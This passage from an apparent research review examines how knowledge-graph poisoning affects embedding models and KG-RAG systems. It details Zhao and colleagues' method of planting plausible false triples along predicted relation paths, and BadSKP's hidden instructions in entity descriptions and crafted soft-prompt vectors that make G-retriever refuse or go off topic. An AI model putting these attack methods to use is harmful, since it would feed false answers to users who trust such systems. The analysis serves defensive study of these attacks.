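| Question | Surrogate of the same type | Surrogate of another type |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 50 | 14 |
| Mitigation | 55 | 22 |
| Diagnosis | 35 | 15 |
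| Treatment | 76 | 50 |

Xi and colleagues conclude that ROAR transfers between models. This is fair for treatment questions, but the other three attacks lost more than half their effect. The preprint reported a more favourable result (see the end of the section on embedding models), but its surrogates differed from the target only in the number of dimensions and layers. An attacker seems to benefit much more from knowing the target model's type than its size.

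### Which models remain untested

ROAR is still the main evidence on poisoning neural models for logical queries, and few later attacks target these models. Most related work studies other problems. *Privacy-Preserved Neural Graph Databases* (2023) deals with people who use queries to extract private facts, and *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA* (2026) covers attacks that alter the question but not the graph. Newer poisoning attacks on multi-hop questions, including those by Liang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, target language models that retrieve from a graph.

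The models have changed since then. Brunink and colleagues distinguish models that encode a whole question, such as GQE and Query2Box, from models that work through it one step at a time and score every entity at each step. ROAR's published tests don't include the second kind. One model of that kind is CQD, from *Complex Query Answering with Neural Link Predictors* (2020), which trains an ordinary link prediction model on single triples and combines its scores to answer longer questions. The attacks in the previous two sections could in principle corrupt the link prediction model, but it is unknown how much this would affect the final answer. CQD shows its intermediate results, which might help someone trace a wrong answer to the step that caused it.

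ROAR's results come from systems that were answering well before the attack, and may not carry over to questions that require predicting several missing links. *Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?* (Gregucci, Xiong et al., 2025) found that in standard benchmarks, up to 98% of some types of multi-step question require the model to predict only one missing link. The paper did not examine ROAR's questions, but before the attack, ROAR's target models had an MRR of 0.56 on Freebase and 0.98 on vulnerability questions, far above the roughly 5% that the best neural model reached on hard two-hop Freebase questions.

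## What happens when a language model retrieves poisoned triples?

Unlike the models in the last three sections, a KG-RAG system looks facts up each time someone asks a question, so a false triple can affect the next answer without retraining.

In *RAG Safety*, Zhao and colleagues added false triples to the graphs behind four published KG-RAG systems and measured how often the systems retrieved them and how often the language model then used them. They ran the systems on the full test sets of WebQSP and Complex WebQuestions (CWQ).

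### What each system retrieves

RoG uses a language model fine-tuned on Freebase. The model writes relation paths that might lead to the answer, such as (filmed in, located in, part of) for the film question. RoG then looks up the chains of triples that follow those paths, and the same model reads the chains and writes the answers.

GCR first collects every path up to a set length from the entity named in the question. A small fine-tuned language model then writes out promising paths and candidate answers, and a general-purpose language model chooses the final answers. The small model can write only paths from that collection, so it cannot invent links. This restriction doesn't protect against poisoning, because the collected paths can include false triples that were added to the graph.

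G-retriever picks the entities and relations whose text is most similar in meaning to the question and joins them into a connected subgraph. A graph neural network compresses the subgraph into a vector, which the language model receives along with the question.

SubgraphRAG scores each triple separately with a small neural network. The score depends on how well the triple's text fits the question and on where the triple lies relative to the entities named in the question. SubgraphRAG then gives the highest-scoring triples to a general-purpose language model as text.

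Zhao and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo as the general-purpose model in GCR and SubgraphRAG. RoG and G-retriever kept their own language models.

### The attack and the Michelle Bachelet question

The attacker can read the graph and add triples to it, but only triples made from entities and relations already in the graph. They don't see the system's replies and have no list of correct answers. The attack has three steps for each question.

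1. Choose wrong answers. GPT-4 suggests answers that are wrong but sound plausible, and the attacker matches them to entities in the graph until there are five. A language model would probably ignore a person's name in reply to a question about a country, so the planted answers need to be the right kind of thing.
2. Predict the relation paths. A language model trained on the graph writes paths that a KG-RAG system might follow to answer the question.
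3. Complete the paths. The attacker starts at the entity named in the question, follows every relation in a path except the last, and then adds a triple that uses the last relation to reach a planted answer.

If the path is (r₁, r₂, …, rₙ) and its first n − 1 relations lead to the entity e, the new triple is (e, rₙ, planted answer). The attacker adds up to four triples for each planted answer, or 20 per question.

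When the graph has no chain that follows the first part of a path, or too few chains to use up the four triples, the attacker picks a random entity as a bridge. For a path with two relations, this requires two new triples: (question entity, r₁, bridge) and (bridge, r₂, planted answer).

One question asks which language people speak in the place that appointed Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, to a government post. Before the attack, RoG followed her nationality to Chile, went from there to Spanish, and answered "Spanish".

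The planted answers were Portuguese, Italian, French, German and Dutch. One of the predicted paths was (nationality, official language). Its first relation already led from Bachelet to Chile, so the attacker only had to add triples such as (Chile, official language, Dutch). After the attack, RoG retrieved seven paths, and only one led to Spanish. Another included the triple (Michelle Bachelet, nationality, Germany). Germany was not a planted answer, so this triple probably came from the random-bridge fallback.

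RoG now answered Italian, German, French and Spanish. It had also retrieved paths to Portuguese and Dutch but left them out. The official list of right answers contains Spanish and four indigenous languages, so the measures from the first section change as follows:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First answer is right | yes | no |
| At least one right answer (Hit) | yes | yes |
| Precision | 1/1 | 1/4 |
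| Recall | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Exact match | no | no |

RoG did not lose its right answer. It put three wrong ones in front of it.

The attack can be much simpler when a question needs only one hop, because the attacker can attach the wrong answer directly to the entity in the question. Most WebQSP questions are of this kind, so attacking many of them may only require writing the wrong answer into the graph.

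### Results on the two question sets

The table shows F1 for each system and the share of questions for which a planted answer came first after the attack. For the random edits, Zhao and colleagues took true triples about the entity in the question, replaced the other entity with a random one, and added 20 of these corrupted triples per question. They did not run G-retriever on CWQ because processing the data would have taken more than 100 hours.

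| Questions and system | F1 before | F1, random edits | F1, attack | Planted answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP, RoG | 70.3% | 67.4% | 38.1% | 42.8% |
| WebQSP, GCR | 71.1% | 70.1% | 63.9% | 14.4% |
| WebQSP, G-retriever | 52.4% | 52.2% | 46.3% | 15.0% |
| WebQSP, SubgraphRAG | 66.9% | 66.1% | 50.2% | 18.9% |
| CWQ, RoG | 54.9% | 49.8% | 36.5% | 43.2% |
| CWQ, GCR | 52.3% | 50.0% | 46.9% | 19.1% |
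| CWQ, SubgraphRAG | 49.7% | 47.4% | 41.8% | 29.0% |

Random edits had little effect on WebQSP, where no system lost more than 3 points. They had a relatively larger effect on CWQ, where they lowered GCR's F1 by 2.3 points, more than 40% of the 5.4-point drop caused by the attack. They also reduced the share of questions for which RoG gave at least one right answer by about half as much as the attack did.

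The comparison with random edits shows that the choice of triples matters, but not whether the relations, the entities or both are responsible. Unlike the attacker's triples, random ones usually use a relation unrelated to the question and may lead to the wrong kind of entity. A fairer test of the path-prediction step would keep the plausible wrong answers and attach them with random relations.

The attack displaced fewer right answers than the share of questions with a planted answer ranked first would suggest. On CWQ, SubgraphRAG ranked a planted answer first for 29.0% of questions, but the share with a right answer first fell by only 7.6 points, from 53.9% to 46.3%. Unless many other questions improved, the planted answers mostly replaced answers that were already wrong. GPT-4 picked the planted answers for their plausibility, so the systems may have given some of them even without an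 attack.

GCR and SubgraphRAG gave more planted answers on CWQ than on WebQSP, yet their scores fell less, which puzzled Zhao and colleagues. This is probably because both systems already made more mistakes on CWQ, and replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower the score.

The figures also count any of the five planted answers as a success, so they don't show how often an attacker could get one particular wrong answer, such as Dutch.

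### Wrong answers beside right ones

After the attack, RoG's exact match on WebQSP fell from 45.8% to 8.9%, but RoG still gave at least one right answer for 75.6% of questions, down from 85.9%. The Bachelet question is therefore fairly typical. The other measures show the same pattern.

| System (WebQSP) | Exact match | At least one right answer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 45.8% → 8.9% | 85.9% → 75.6% | 74.0% → 34.2% | 76.1% → 63.9% |
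| GCR | 44.3% → 34.5% | 89.8% → 85.8% | 77.6% → 69.5% | 74.6% → 69.6% |
| G-retriever | 31.9% → 25.9% | 72.4% → 67.4% | 66.4% → 54.9% | 54.5% → 48.0% |
| SubgraphRAG | 51.3% → 27.5% | 80.3% → 76.0% | 74.0% → 55.1% | 68.1% → 62.1% |

RoG's precision fell by more than half, while its recall fell by about a sixth. Much of the damage therefore came from wrong answers added beside right ones. SubgraphRAG lost 46% of its exact matches on WebQSP and 21% on CWQ. (One passage in the paper gives 65% and 34%, but its table of results supports the lower figures.)

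Zhao and colleagues define the attacker's goal more strictly, as an output that contains no right answer. The attack was much less successful by that standard. The share of WebQSP questions without a right answer rose from 14.1% to 24.4% for RoG, and by 4 to 5 percentage points for each of the other systems.

The effect of the extra answers depends on who uses them. Someone who reads that people in Chile speak Italian, German, French and Spanish might spot the problem or believe all four. A program that takes only the first answer would be wrong much more often than before, since RoG's first answer was right for only 48.5% of WebQSP questions, down from 79.6%.

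The usual scoring of these systems could miss most of this damage. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, compared several papers with their published code. RoG's developers say their main measure is Hits@1, which should check only the first answer, but their code accepts a right answer anywhere in the output. It would therefore count the Bachelet reply as a success both before and after the attack. Such scoring can even accept "not Barack Obama" when the right answer is Barack Obama.

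### Retrieval, generation and RoG's weakness

Zhao and colleagues traced the false triples through RoG and SubgraphRAG to see where the attack succeeded. Both systems retrieved at least one false triple for more than 90% of the questions. This is unsurprising because retrievers select triples for relevance and cannot check whether they are true. For a question about Chile's languages, (Chile, official language, Dutch) is as relevant as (Chile, official language, Spanish).

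The language models were more selective. When SubgraphRAG retrieved a planted answer for a CWQ question, it included one in its reply only about half the time. But when either system included planted answers, they usually made up a large part of the reply.

To test how much the final language model matters, the researchers kept RoG's retrieved paths and changed the model that reads them. The results below are for WebQSP.

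| Model that writes the answers | F1 before | F1 after | Relative loss | Exact match before | Exact match after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 41.0% | 22.8% | 44% | 7.5% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 54.2% | 32.0% | 41% | 26.8% | 5.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 56.5% | 36.2% | 36% | 31.0% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4 | 61.3% | 37.3% | 39% | 41.3% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 57.7% | 33.0% | 43% | 41.9% | 11.8% |
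| RoG's own model | 70.3% | 38.1% | 46% | 45.8% | 8.9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models with stronger graph reasoning are also more sensitive to poisoning, but the evidence for this is weak. RoG's own model had the best F1 before the attack and the largest relative loss, but Llama-2-7B-chat had the worst F1 and lost almost as much. RoG's model also still had the highest F1 after the attack. More strikingly, all six models lost a similar share of their F1, between 36% and 46%.

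The table also casts doubt on the researchers' explanation for why GCR did so much better than RoG. They suggest that GCR is safer because one model proposes answers and a separate, general-purpose model makes the final choice. But that final model, GPT-3.5-turbo, lost 36% of its F1 when it read RoG's retrieved paths and 10% in GCR, so the difference must come largely from what the rest of GCR passes to it.

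A likely reason is that Zhao and colleagues used RoG's own path-writing model to predict relation paths, so they placed the false triples on the paths that RoG was likely to look up. They argue that the attack still counts as black-box because the model is public and the attacker never observes the running system. That is reasonable if a company deploys a public model unchanged. But using the same model makes RoG a special case, and its results shouldn't be generalized to other KG-RAG systems.

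The attack cut SubgraphRAG's F1 on WebQSP by a quarter, even though SubgraphRAG doesn't use RoG's model to select triples. The attack therefore doesn't depend entirely on the target selecting triples with the same model that generated the attack's paths. Repeating the attack on RoG with paths from an unrelated model would show how much sharing a model contributes.

An attacker would also need a path-writing model suited to the target graph. RoG trains its model on the shortest paths between the entities in each question and the correct answers. Someone attacking a company's private graph would probably have to train a new model on questions with known answers, though these need not include the target questions.

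### Small graphs, older models and faulty answer keys

For each question in this experiment, the systems searched only that question's own subgraph of Freebase, extracted in advance around the entity the question names. These subgraphs averaged about 4,200 triples, so the 20 false triples made up about 0.5% of what the systems could search.

A larger graph might make little difference to a system that starts at the question's entity and follows links. A system that searches by similarity might retrieve the false triples less often, because it would have far more true ones to choose from.

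Separate pieces also keep the attacks from interfering with each other. In one shared graph, attacking every WebQSP question could require up to 32,560 false triples. False triples planted for one question about Chile could change the answers to other questions, which might strengthen the attack or make it easier to notice.

The language models are old by late-2026 standards. The main results rely on GPT-3.5-turbo and fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, all from 2023. The newest of the six models compared, DeepSeek-V3-0324, dates from March 2025. It kept the most exact matches after the attack but lost a larger share of its F1 than GPT-4 did, so these results don't clearly show whether newer models are safer.

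The answer keys have problems too. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 question sets by hand. They judged only 52% of 100 sampled WebQSP questions and 49.3% of 300 sampled CWQ questions to be correct. The WebQSP sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be between about 42% and 62%.

Some answer keys in WebQSP are wrong. For "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?", the key is 2005, which is a year. Others are out of date, such as the one that names Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as the current president of Peru. Some questions have no factual answer, such as what to do in Atlanta with children. Exact matching also rejects correct answers, such as "Australian dollar" for the name of Australia's currency, because the key is "AUD".

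These errors make the scores hard to interpret, because the scores measure agreement with an answer key that is sometimes wrong. GCR gave at least one answer that matched the key for 90% of WebQSP questions. If only about half of the questions are sound, GCR must have matched many faulty keys. This is possible because the keys and the systems' facts both come from Freebase, so a system can reproduce an outdated fact and get credit for it.

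The change in scores after the attack is more trustworthy than the scores themselves, because the same faulty answer key is used before and after. A planted answer could occasionally be true but missing from the key, though this is probably rare because the attacker asks GPT-4 for wrong answers.

### Failures that need no false triple

Missing facts can also produce wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues tested this by removing facts that a system could infer from others. For example, they might remove the triple stating that Jaxon is Justin Bieber's brother, but keep those stating that Jeremy Bieber is Justin's parent and Jaxon is Jeremy's child. They found these facts by searching three graphs for reliable logical rules, then had GPT-4 write a question about each one.

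With lenient scoring, RoG's F1 fell from 44.0% on the complete graph to 33.2% on the incomplete one. PoG, a system that breaks a question into parts and explores the graph step by step, fell from 30.2% to 18.6%. The questions were still answerable, since GPT-3.5-turbo answered 84% to 88% of them correctly when given the remaining facts and the rule that connects them.

About 70% of the failures occurred because the system did not retrieve the alternative route. In the other 30%, it retrieved the route but still answered wrongly. When asked who the actor Ian Holm's spouse was, one system retrieved a triple naming Penelope Wilton but answered "Marriage". It had also retrieved many irrelevant paths through award nominees, some of which ended in a type of union.

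These retrieval failures help explain why Zhao and colleagues' attack works. Systems often miss a true answer that they can reach only by an indirect path, and the attacker puts a false one on a direct path. G-retriever was an exception in both studies, scoring about the same with and without the missing facts and losing relatively little to poisoning. It searches by text similarity, so it depends less on any single link, but its scores were also low to begin with.

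Where facts are missing matters more than how many are missing. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) deleted up to 30% of the supporting triples for each question and tested 13 systems. They used KGQAGen-10k, a newer question set from Zhang and colleagues, who checked a sample of 300 questions and found 96% of them accurate.

| Triples deleted | Change in F1, across the 13 systems |
|---|---|
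| Near the answer | −10.3 to −21.3 points |
| At random | −1.9 to −12.1 points |
| Near the question's entity but not touching the answer | −4.2 to +24.1 points |

Deleting triples near the answer did the most damage to every system. Deleting those around the question's entity sometimes helped, perhaps because it removed distractions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model that read the triples as text, lost the most. Its high score of 85.3% on the complete graph did not make it robust. Zhao and colleagues did not test deletions, but these results suggest that an attacker who could delete triples would do the most damage by starting near the answer.

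Better language models don't seem to solve the problem of missing facts. In *GRACE*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Qwen3.5, a much newer model, on 4,028 multiple-choice questions about Wikidata. In one condition, they removed a triple that the answer depended on and left related facts in place. The right choice was then "Insufficient information to answer", but without the researchers' additions, the model chose it only 55.4% of the time.

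*Explore-over-Graph* (2026) instead uses an embedding model to suggest the missing entities. This improved results on incomplete graphs with several language models, which suggests that a stronger language model isn't enough. But it could also give attackers another way to attack the system, because a false triple that shifts the embeddings, as in the earlier sections, might lead it to suggest a wrong entity that no triple in the graph supports.

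Rewording the question can apparently do more damage than poisoning the graph. *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA* tested GNN-RAG, which uses a graph neural network to pick candidate answers from a subgraph. The attacker rewrites a question without changing its answer or the entities it names, for example by reversing the order of its hops.

| Question | CWQ | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.9% | 74.3% |
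| Relation replaced by a synonym | 20.3% | 50.9% |
| Restructured | 0.68% | 0.49% |

The figures are the share of questions for which the right entity appeared in the output. For the restructured CWQ questions, 74% of the retrieved subgraphs still contained the right answer. When the researchers used the original subgraph with the restructured question, the score returned to 52.8%. They conclude that nearly all the damage happens when the system builds the subgraph.

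That conclusion needs some caution because rebuilding the subgraphs may itself have lowered the score by many points, whether or not the new wording was also to blame. With the original subgraphs, the model scored 57% to 58% on CWQ under every rewording, by a slightly different count. The synonym swaps supposedly left the subgraphs unchanged, so they shouldn't have cut the score to 20.3%.

EPR-KGQA, a system that retrieves by matching small patterns of relations, avoided the collapse, scoring 59.2% on the restructured CWQ questions and 64.3% on the restructured WebQSP questions.

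These failures complicate detecting poisoning from a drop in accuracy, because an operator who sees more wrong answers would have to rule out missing facts and a change in how people phrase their questions. Zhao and colleagues' random edits control for part of this by showing how the same systems respond to the same number of careless additions.

### Later attacks on existing graphs

G-retriever's resistance to poisoning has proved limited. In *BadSKP*, Lyu, Han and colleagues (2026) attacked G-retriever with hidden instructions instead of false facts. Many graphs include a short text description of each entity, where an attacker can add an instruction for the language model to read.

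In a test with ten questions about Cornell University, one such instruction made RoG and two similar systems refuse to answer, but G-retriever answered correctly. G-retriever receives the subgraph both as text and as a vector, and the vector appeared to keep it focused on the question. When the researchers replaced the vector with zeros or random numbers, G-retriever also followed the hidden instruction and refused to answer.

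Lyu and colleagues then designed an attack on the vector itself. The attacker adds up to 15 new entities around a chosen one and adjusts their descriptions until the graph neural network produces a vector that leads to a refusal or an irrelevant answer. The attack succeeded 88% to 100% of the time on G-retriever, for questions about four chosen entities, and 70% to 91% of the time on GNP, another system that uses such vectors.

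This attacker knows far more than the one in Zhao and colleagues' experiment and has full access to the language model and the graph neural network. The attacker also adds new entities, which Zhao and colleagues rule out.

The claim that these systems resist text-only attacks holds for attacks meant to cause refusals, which succeeded at most 3% of the time on G-retriever and 13% on GNP. It doesn't hold as well for attacks meant to cause irrelevant answers, which succeeded 33% to 62% of the time on G-retriever and 67% to 88% on GNP. Some of these irrelevant answers may be ordinary mistakes, since before any attack G-retriever was right on only 55% to 73% of questions that didn't involve the chosen entities.

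*Making Theft Useless* (2026) proposes that the owners of a valuable graph add false facts to it themselves, so that anyone who steals a copy gets unreliable answers. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) studies corrupted graphs that mislead AI agents.

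## When does a language model follow the graph rather than its own knowledge?

A false triple can be in the graph, and even in the model's prompt, without changing the answer. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, SubgraphRAG often retrieved a planted answer and then left it out of its reply. The language model may have learned the correct answer in training, for example that people in Chile speak Spanish, or it may make little use of the graph.

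### Models that barely used the graph's meaning

*Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (Raman, Chan and colleagues, 2020) was an early test of whether corrupting a whole graph would affect how models answered questions. The graph was ConceptNet, which stores everyday knowledge as triples such as (child, at location, classroom). The models answered multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA (CSQA) and OpenBookQA (OBQA). Each model combined BERT, a small language model from 2018, with a graph encoder, either RN or MHGRN, which turned the part of the graph around a question into a vector.

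The researchers trained each model on the original graph, froze it, and then replaced the graph with a corrupted one. They corrupted it in five ways:

- swapping relations between random pairs of triples
- replacing each relation with the one that a scoring model considered least likely
- rewiring each triple to a new tail that was not a neighbour of its head
- deleting all but ten triples
- training a program by trial and error to choose implausible relations that kept the model's answers right

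The table shows accuracy in each case.

| Graph | CSQA, RN | CSQA, MHGRN | OBQA, RN | OBQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (text only) | 53.4% | 53.4% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| Original | 56.9% | 57.2% | 66.8% | 68.0% |
| Relations swapped | 53.4% | 53.4% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| Relations replaced | 53.4% | 52.2% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Triples rewired | 53.4% | 52.2% | 66.6% | 67.0% |
| All but ten deleted | 52.2% | 51.0% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
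| Trained program | 55.2% | 55.5% | 67.3% | 67.7% |

On OBQA, no corruption lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, or five of the 500 test questions. The models can't have been getting much from the facts, since they did almost as well with ten triples as with the whole graph. Replacing the graph's vector with zeros left accuracy at 64.8% and 66.4%, so most of the advantage over the text-only model probably came from differences in training.

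On CSQA, the graph added less than four points, and the four simpler corruptions removed all of that benefit. The trained program kept about half of it, even though it lowered the average plausibility score of the graph's triples from 0.94 to about 0.32. One question asked what kind of cards James chose instead of printed ones. The original graph listed "handwritten" as the antonym of "print". The program changed the relation to "not desires", which makes no sense here, but the model still answered correctly.

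Raman and colleagues conclude that the models don't use the graph as a person would. This seems right, but the trained program was rewarded for preserving correct answers, so its results show only that some nonsensical graphs are harmless. An attacker would instead look for triples that favour a wrong answer.

A nonsensical graph can also be worse than none. Chan, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *SALKG*, shuffled either the relation labels or the entity labels throughout the graph and tested six combinations of text model and graph encoder on CSQA. With MHGRN and RoBERTa, a stronger text model than BERT, accuracy fell from 73.1% to about 67%, compared with 69.7% for RoBERTa alone. (One sentence in the paper has the shuffled graphs doing better, but its results show the reverse.)

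The researchers also built a version that learns how much weight to give the graph for each question. Shuffling the graph lowered its score by 0.6 to 2.3 points, compared with 0.9 to 5.8 for the ordinary models. Another version, which they also trained to focus on particular parts of the graph, was often the most accurate with the original graph but lost 2.3 to 9.1 points. Being able to ignore the graph therefore helped, at least when the whole graph was shuffled. A model would have much less reason to ignore a graph because of a single plausible false triple.

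### Triples as text and triples as vectors

RoG and SubgraphRAG give the language model its triples only as text, so the model processes (Chile, official language, Dutch) much as it would a sentence. G-retriever and GNP add a vector, called a soft prompt, before the text. This vector has the same numerical form that the model uses for words, but it doesn't correspond to any actual word.

In the Cornell University test, both systems with soft prompts resisted the hidden instruction that misled the text-only ones. Lyu and colleagues explain this gap by what they call semantic anchoring. The soft prompt summarises the entities around the subject of the question, which should keep the model's internal state close to the question and away from an unrelated instruction. They define the strength of this effect as

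anchoring margin = similarity to the question's words − similarity to the hidden instruction's words

where both similarities are measured from the model's internal state just before it writes its answer. Over ten questions, the soft prompt significantly increased the similarity to the question's words. A soft prompt computed from the poisoned subgraph protected the model as well as a clean one did. But an attacker who can shape the vector can turn the same effect against the system, which is how Lyu and colleagues' own attack works.

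Soft prompts may not give general protection. Without its soft prompt, G-retriever followed the hidden instruction, but it also got the question wrong when there was no hidden instruction, answering that Cornell had no associated newspapers. The result may therefore show only how a broken system behaves.

The resistance also depends on the type of graph neural network. A simple hidden instruction never caused a refusal with one type, but caused one 22%, 44% and 62% of the time with three others.

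Unlike a hidden instruction to refuse, a false triple about Chile's languages is on topic, so keeping the model focused on the question may not keep the triple out. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, G-retriever, which has a soft prompt, put a planted answer first about as often as GCR, which doesn't.

### When the model's memory and the prompt disagree

Recent language models store far more facts than BERT did, but they still readily repeat a false statement that contradicts those facts. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five of them on 450 facts, mostly about creative works. In the simplest test, the prompt gave one sentence stating a wrong answer, such as the wrong director of a film, and then asked the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the wrong answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. A KG-RAG system creates a similar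 situation when it retrieves a false triple and misses the true one.

The models accepted the false sentence less often when they had already answered the question and then saw the sentence as a new source. Claude gave the wrong answer 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Well-known facts were harder to override in this test. Llama 4 Maverick accepted the false answer for 84.6% of the least-known third of the facts, measured by Wikipedia page views, but for only 53.8% of the best-known third. Some of its original answers about obscure facts were probably guesses, which would be easy to override.

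By contrast, when the false sentence came before the question, how well known the fact was made little difference for four of the five models. Being well known therefore seems to protect a fact much more once the model has stated its own answer. KG-RAG systems usually supply the triples before the model answers, so they miss most of this protection.

When models answer wrongly from altered text, they seldom revert to what they remember. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the entities in documents with fictitious ones, which made models less accurate. But on reasoning questions, only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers matched the correct answer for the original document.

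Whether a model follows a false statement can depend more on the wording of the prompt than on the fact in question. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to answer only from a document containing a false sentence, they followed that sentence nearly every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model.

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) reports a similar effect with six models and 125 questions about Wikidata. Given no facts, the models had an average F1 (word overlap with the correct answer) of 0.299 when free to answer from memory and 0.035 when told to use only the provided facts. Developers often include this instruction to stop a model from making things up, but it also prevents the model from using its memory to correct a false triple.

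*TruthfulRAG* (2025) measures how uncertain the model is about its answer with and without a path from the graph. If the path makes the model less certain, the path may contradict something the model learned in training. *TruthfulRAG* is designed to make the model follow the path in such cases, on the assumption that the graph is right. If the graph has been poisoned, this method could help the attacker.

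In multi-hop questions, the model may have to combine a false triple with facts from memory. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) found that models struggle to do this. A triple that puts Manchester in England might therefore not lead to the answer "United Kingdom" if the model has to supply the last step itself. But a KG-RAG system usually retrieves that step too, so the attacker doesn't have to depend on the model's reasoning.

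### True and false triples side by side

An attacker who only inserts triples leaves the true ones in the graph, so the model often receives both true and false triples. This should favour the true answer when the model already learned it in training. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) describes research in which models accepted a single coherent piece of false evidence but favoured what they had learned in training when given evidence for both sides.

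However, an attacker can insert several false triples to outnumber the true one. *Task Matters* (2025) found that repeating a claim made models rely on it more, and that their remaining mistakes tended to be answers that appeared more often in the prompt. RoG faced such an imbalance in the Bachelet question.

The two triples may not conflict, because a country can have several official languages. A model given both Spanish and Dutch as answers therefore has no logical reason to reject either. A question with only one possible answer, such as someone's date of birth, forces the model to choose.

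Unrelated triples seem to do little harm. Canedo kept the triples needed for the answer and replaced the rest, about half the prompt, with triples from another question. F1 changed by only 0.003. Random edits also had a small effect in Zhao and colleagues' experiment on WebQSP. These results suggest that a false triple has to compete directly with the right answer to do harm.

### Larger models and reasoning models

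Studies disagree about whether larger models are harder to mislead. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), which tested question answering and code generation, found that larger models stick more closely to what they learned in training. But according to *MillStone* (2025), the earlier study ConflictBank found that larger models were more susceptible to conflicting evidence than smaller ones in the same family, and more likely to favour whichever evidence came last.

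The type of knowledge may explain part of the difference. *That's Deprecated!* suggests that larger models stick more firmly to common knowledge but also follow instructions better, so they are easier to steer towards the prompt when the information is rare.

Size doesn't explain Canedo's results well either. When the whole subgraph came from another question, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Mini scored slightly higher than with no graph, while the scores of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell almost to zero. The prompts in the two conditions differed, so the exact changes are uncertain, but they differed in the same way for every model. Zhao and colleagues' comparison of language models also showed no clear benefit from a stronger one.

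Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, have some advantage. *IRB* (2026) found that they handled irrelevant documents better, although every model reasoned less when given documents. Some of the questions contained a false assumption. Models that could recognise from memory that the assumption was false often tried to answer anyway when they had retrieved material, but did better when that material was obviously unhelpful. A well-chosen false triple is relevant to the question, so it is closer to the case in which the models did badly. An AI agent may also accept a false triple if it treats whatever its tools return as reliable.

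### Questions the model can't answer alone

Whether a model follows the graph depends most clearly on whether it already knows the answer. Canedo gave models the subgraph for a different question and left them free to use their own knowledge. Their F1 was 0.551 on questions they could already answer and 0.006 on the others. Canedo points out that this was not a poisoning experiment, because the triples were irrelevant rather than false and the true evidence was missing. It does show that, without that evidence, the models could only answer correctly from memory.

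Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, tested the opposite case, in which the model has no relevant memory. They built a graph of fictional drugs and diseases and asked four models multiple-choice questions about it. Without the graph, the models did no better than guessing. With it, all four, from the weakest (GPT-4.1 nano) to the strongest (GPT-5.2), answered 99% to 100% of the questions correctly. Since the models followed invented facts this reliably, they would probably accept a false triple about a real but unfamiliar drug just as readily.

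The same researchers included 24 textbook facts about which drugs treat which diseases. All four models already had this knowledge, so the graph added nothing. Because the graph matched what the models had learned, this result doesn't show whether they would have followed the graph if its facts had been false.

Models can sometimes guess recent facts. For 13 drugs approved in 2026, the models chose correctly about 84% of the time without the graph, often because part of a drug's name indicates its class. Models might be less likely to follow a false triple that contradicts such a clue, but a patient's record or a company's internal part number doesn't offer one.

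Questions whose answers exist mainly in the graph are therefore the most exposed, especially if the system tells the model to use only the graph and fails to retrieve the true triple. A graph is also most useful for these questions. Zhao and colleagues tested their attack on Freebase, much of which covers well-known people and places, so their results may understate the risk to a private graph. However, an attacker would usually find it harder to get permission to edit a private graph.

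## What happens when a program or an AI agent queries a poisoned graph directly?

When a triple is false, a language model can sometimes rely on what it learned in training instead, but a database query returns whatever matches its pattern. The damage to query results therefore depends largely on the kind of question.

### One edit, four questions

Suppose a graph describes three invented bridges.

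| Bridge | Crosses | Designer | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Bridge | River Wen | Anna Berg | 300 m |
| Birch Bridge | River Wen | Carl Holt | 450 m |
| Cedar Bridge | River Oss | Anna Berg | 600 m |

One attacker inserts the false triple (Cedar Bridge, crosses, River Wen). Another attacker, working on a clean copy of the graph, deletes the true triple (Birch Bridge, crosses, River Wen).

| Question | Original answer | After the insertion | After the deletion |
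|---|---|---|---|
| Which river does Cedar Bridge cross? | Oss | Oss and Wen | Oss |
| Which bridge over the Wen did Anna Berg design? | Alder | Alder and Cedar | Alder |
| How many bridges cross the Wen? | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| What is the longest bridge over the Wen? | Birch | Cedar | Alder |

For the simple lookup, the false triple adds a second answer beside the true one, as it did for the film question in the first section. The question about Anna Berg has two conditions, and a wrong answer has to meet both. Cedar Bridge already had the right designer, so the attacker only had to add the link to the river. An attacker who wanted to add a wrong answer with little effort would pick an entity like this, which fails only one condition.

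Counts and superlatives are more exposed because they return a single result. The count becomes 3, and the true count doesn't appear beside it. To find the longest bridge, the query sorts the matching bridges by length and keeps the top one. Cedar Bridge really is 600 metres long, so once the false triple places it over the Wen, it replaces Birch Bridge as the answer. The attacker didn't have to change any fact about Birch Bridge or falsify a length.

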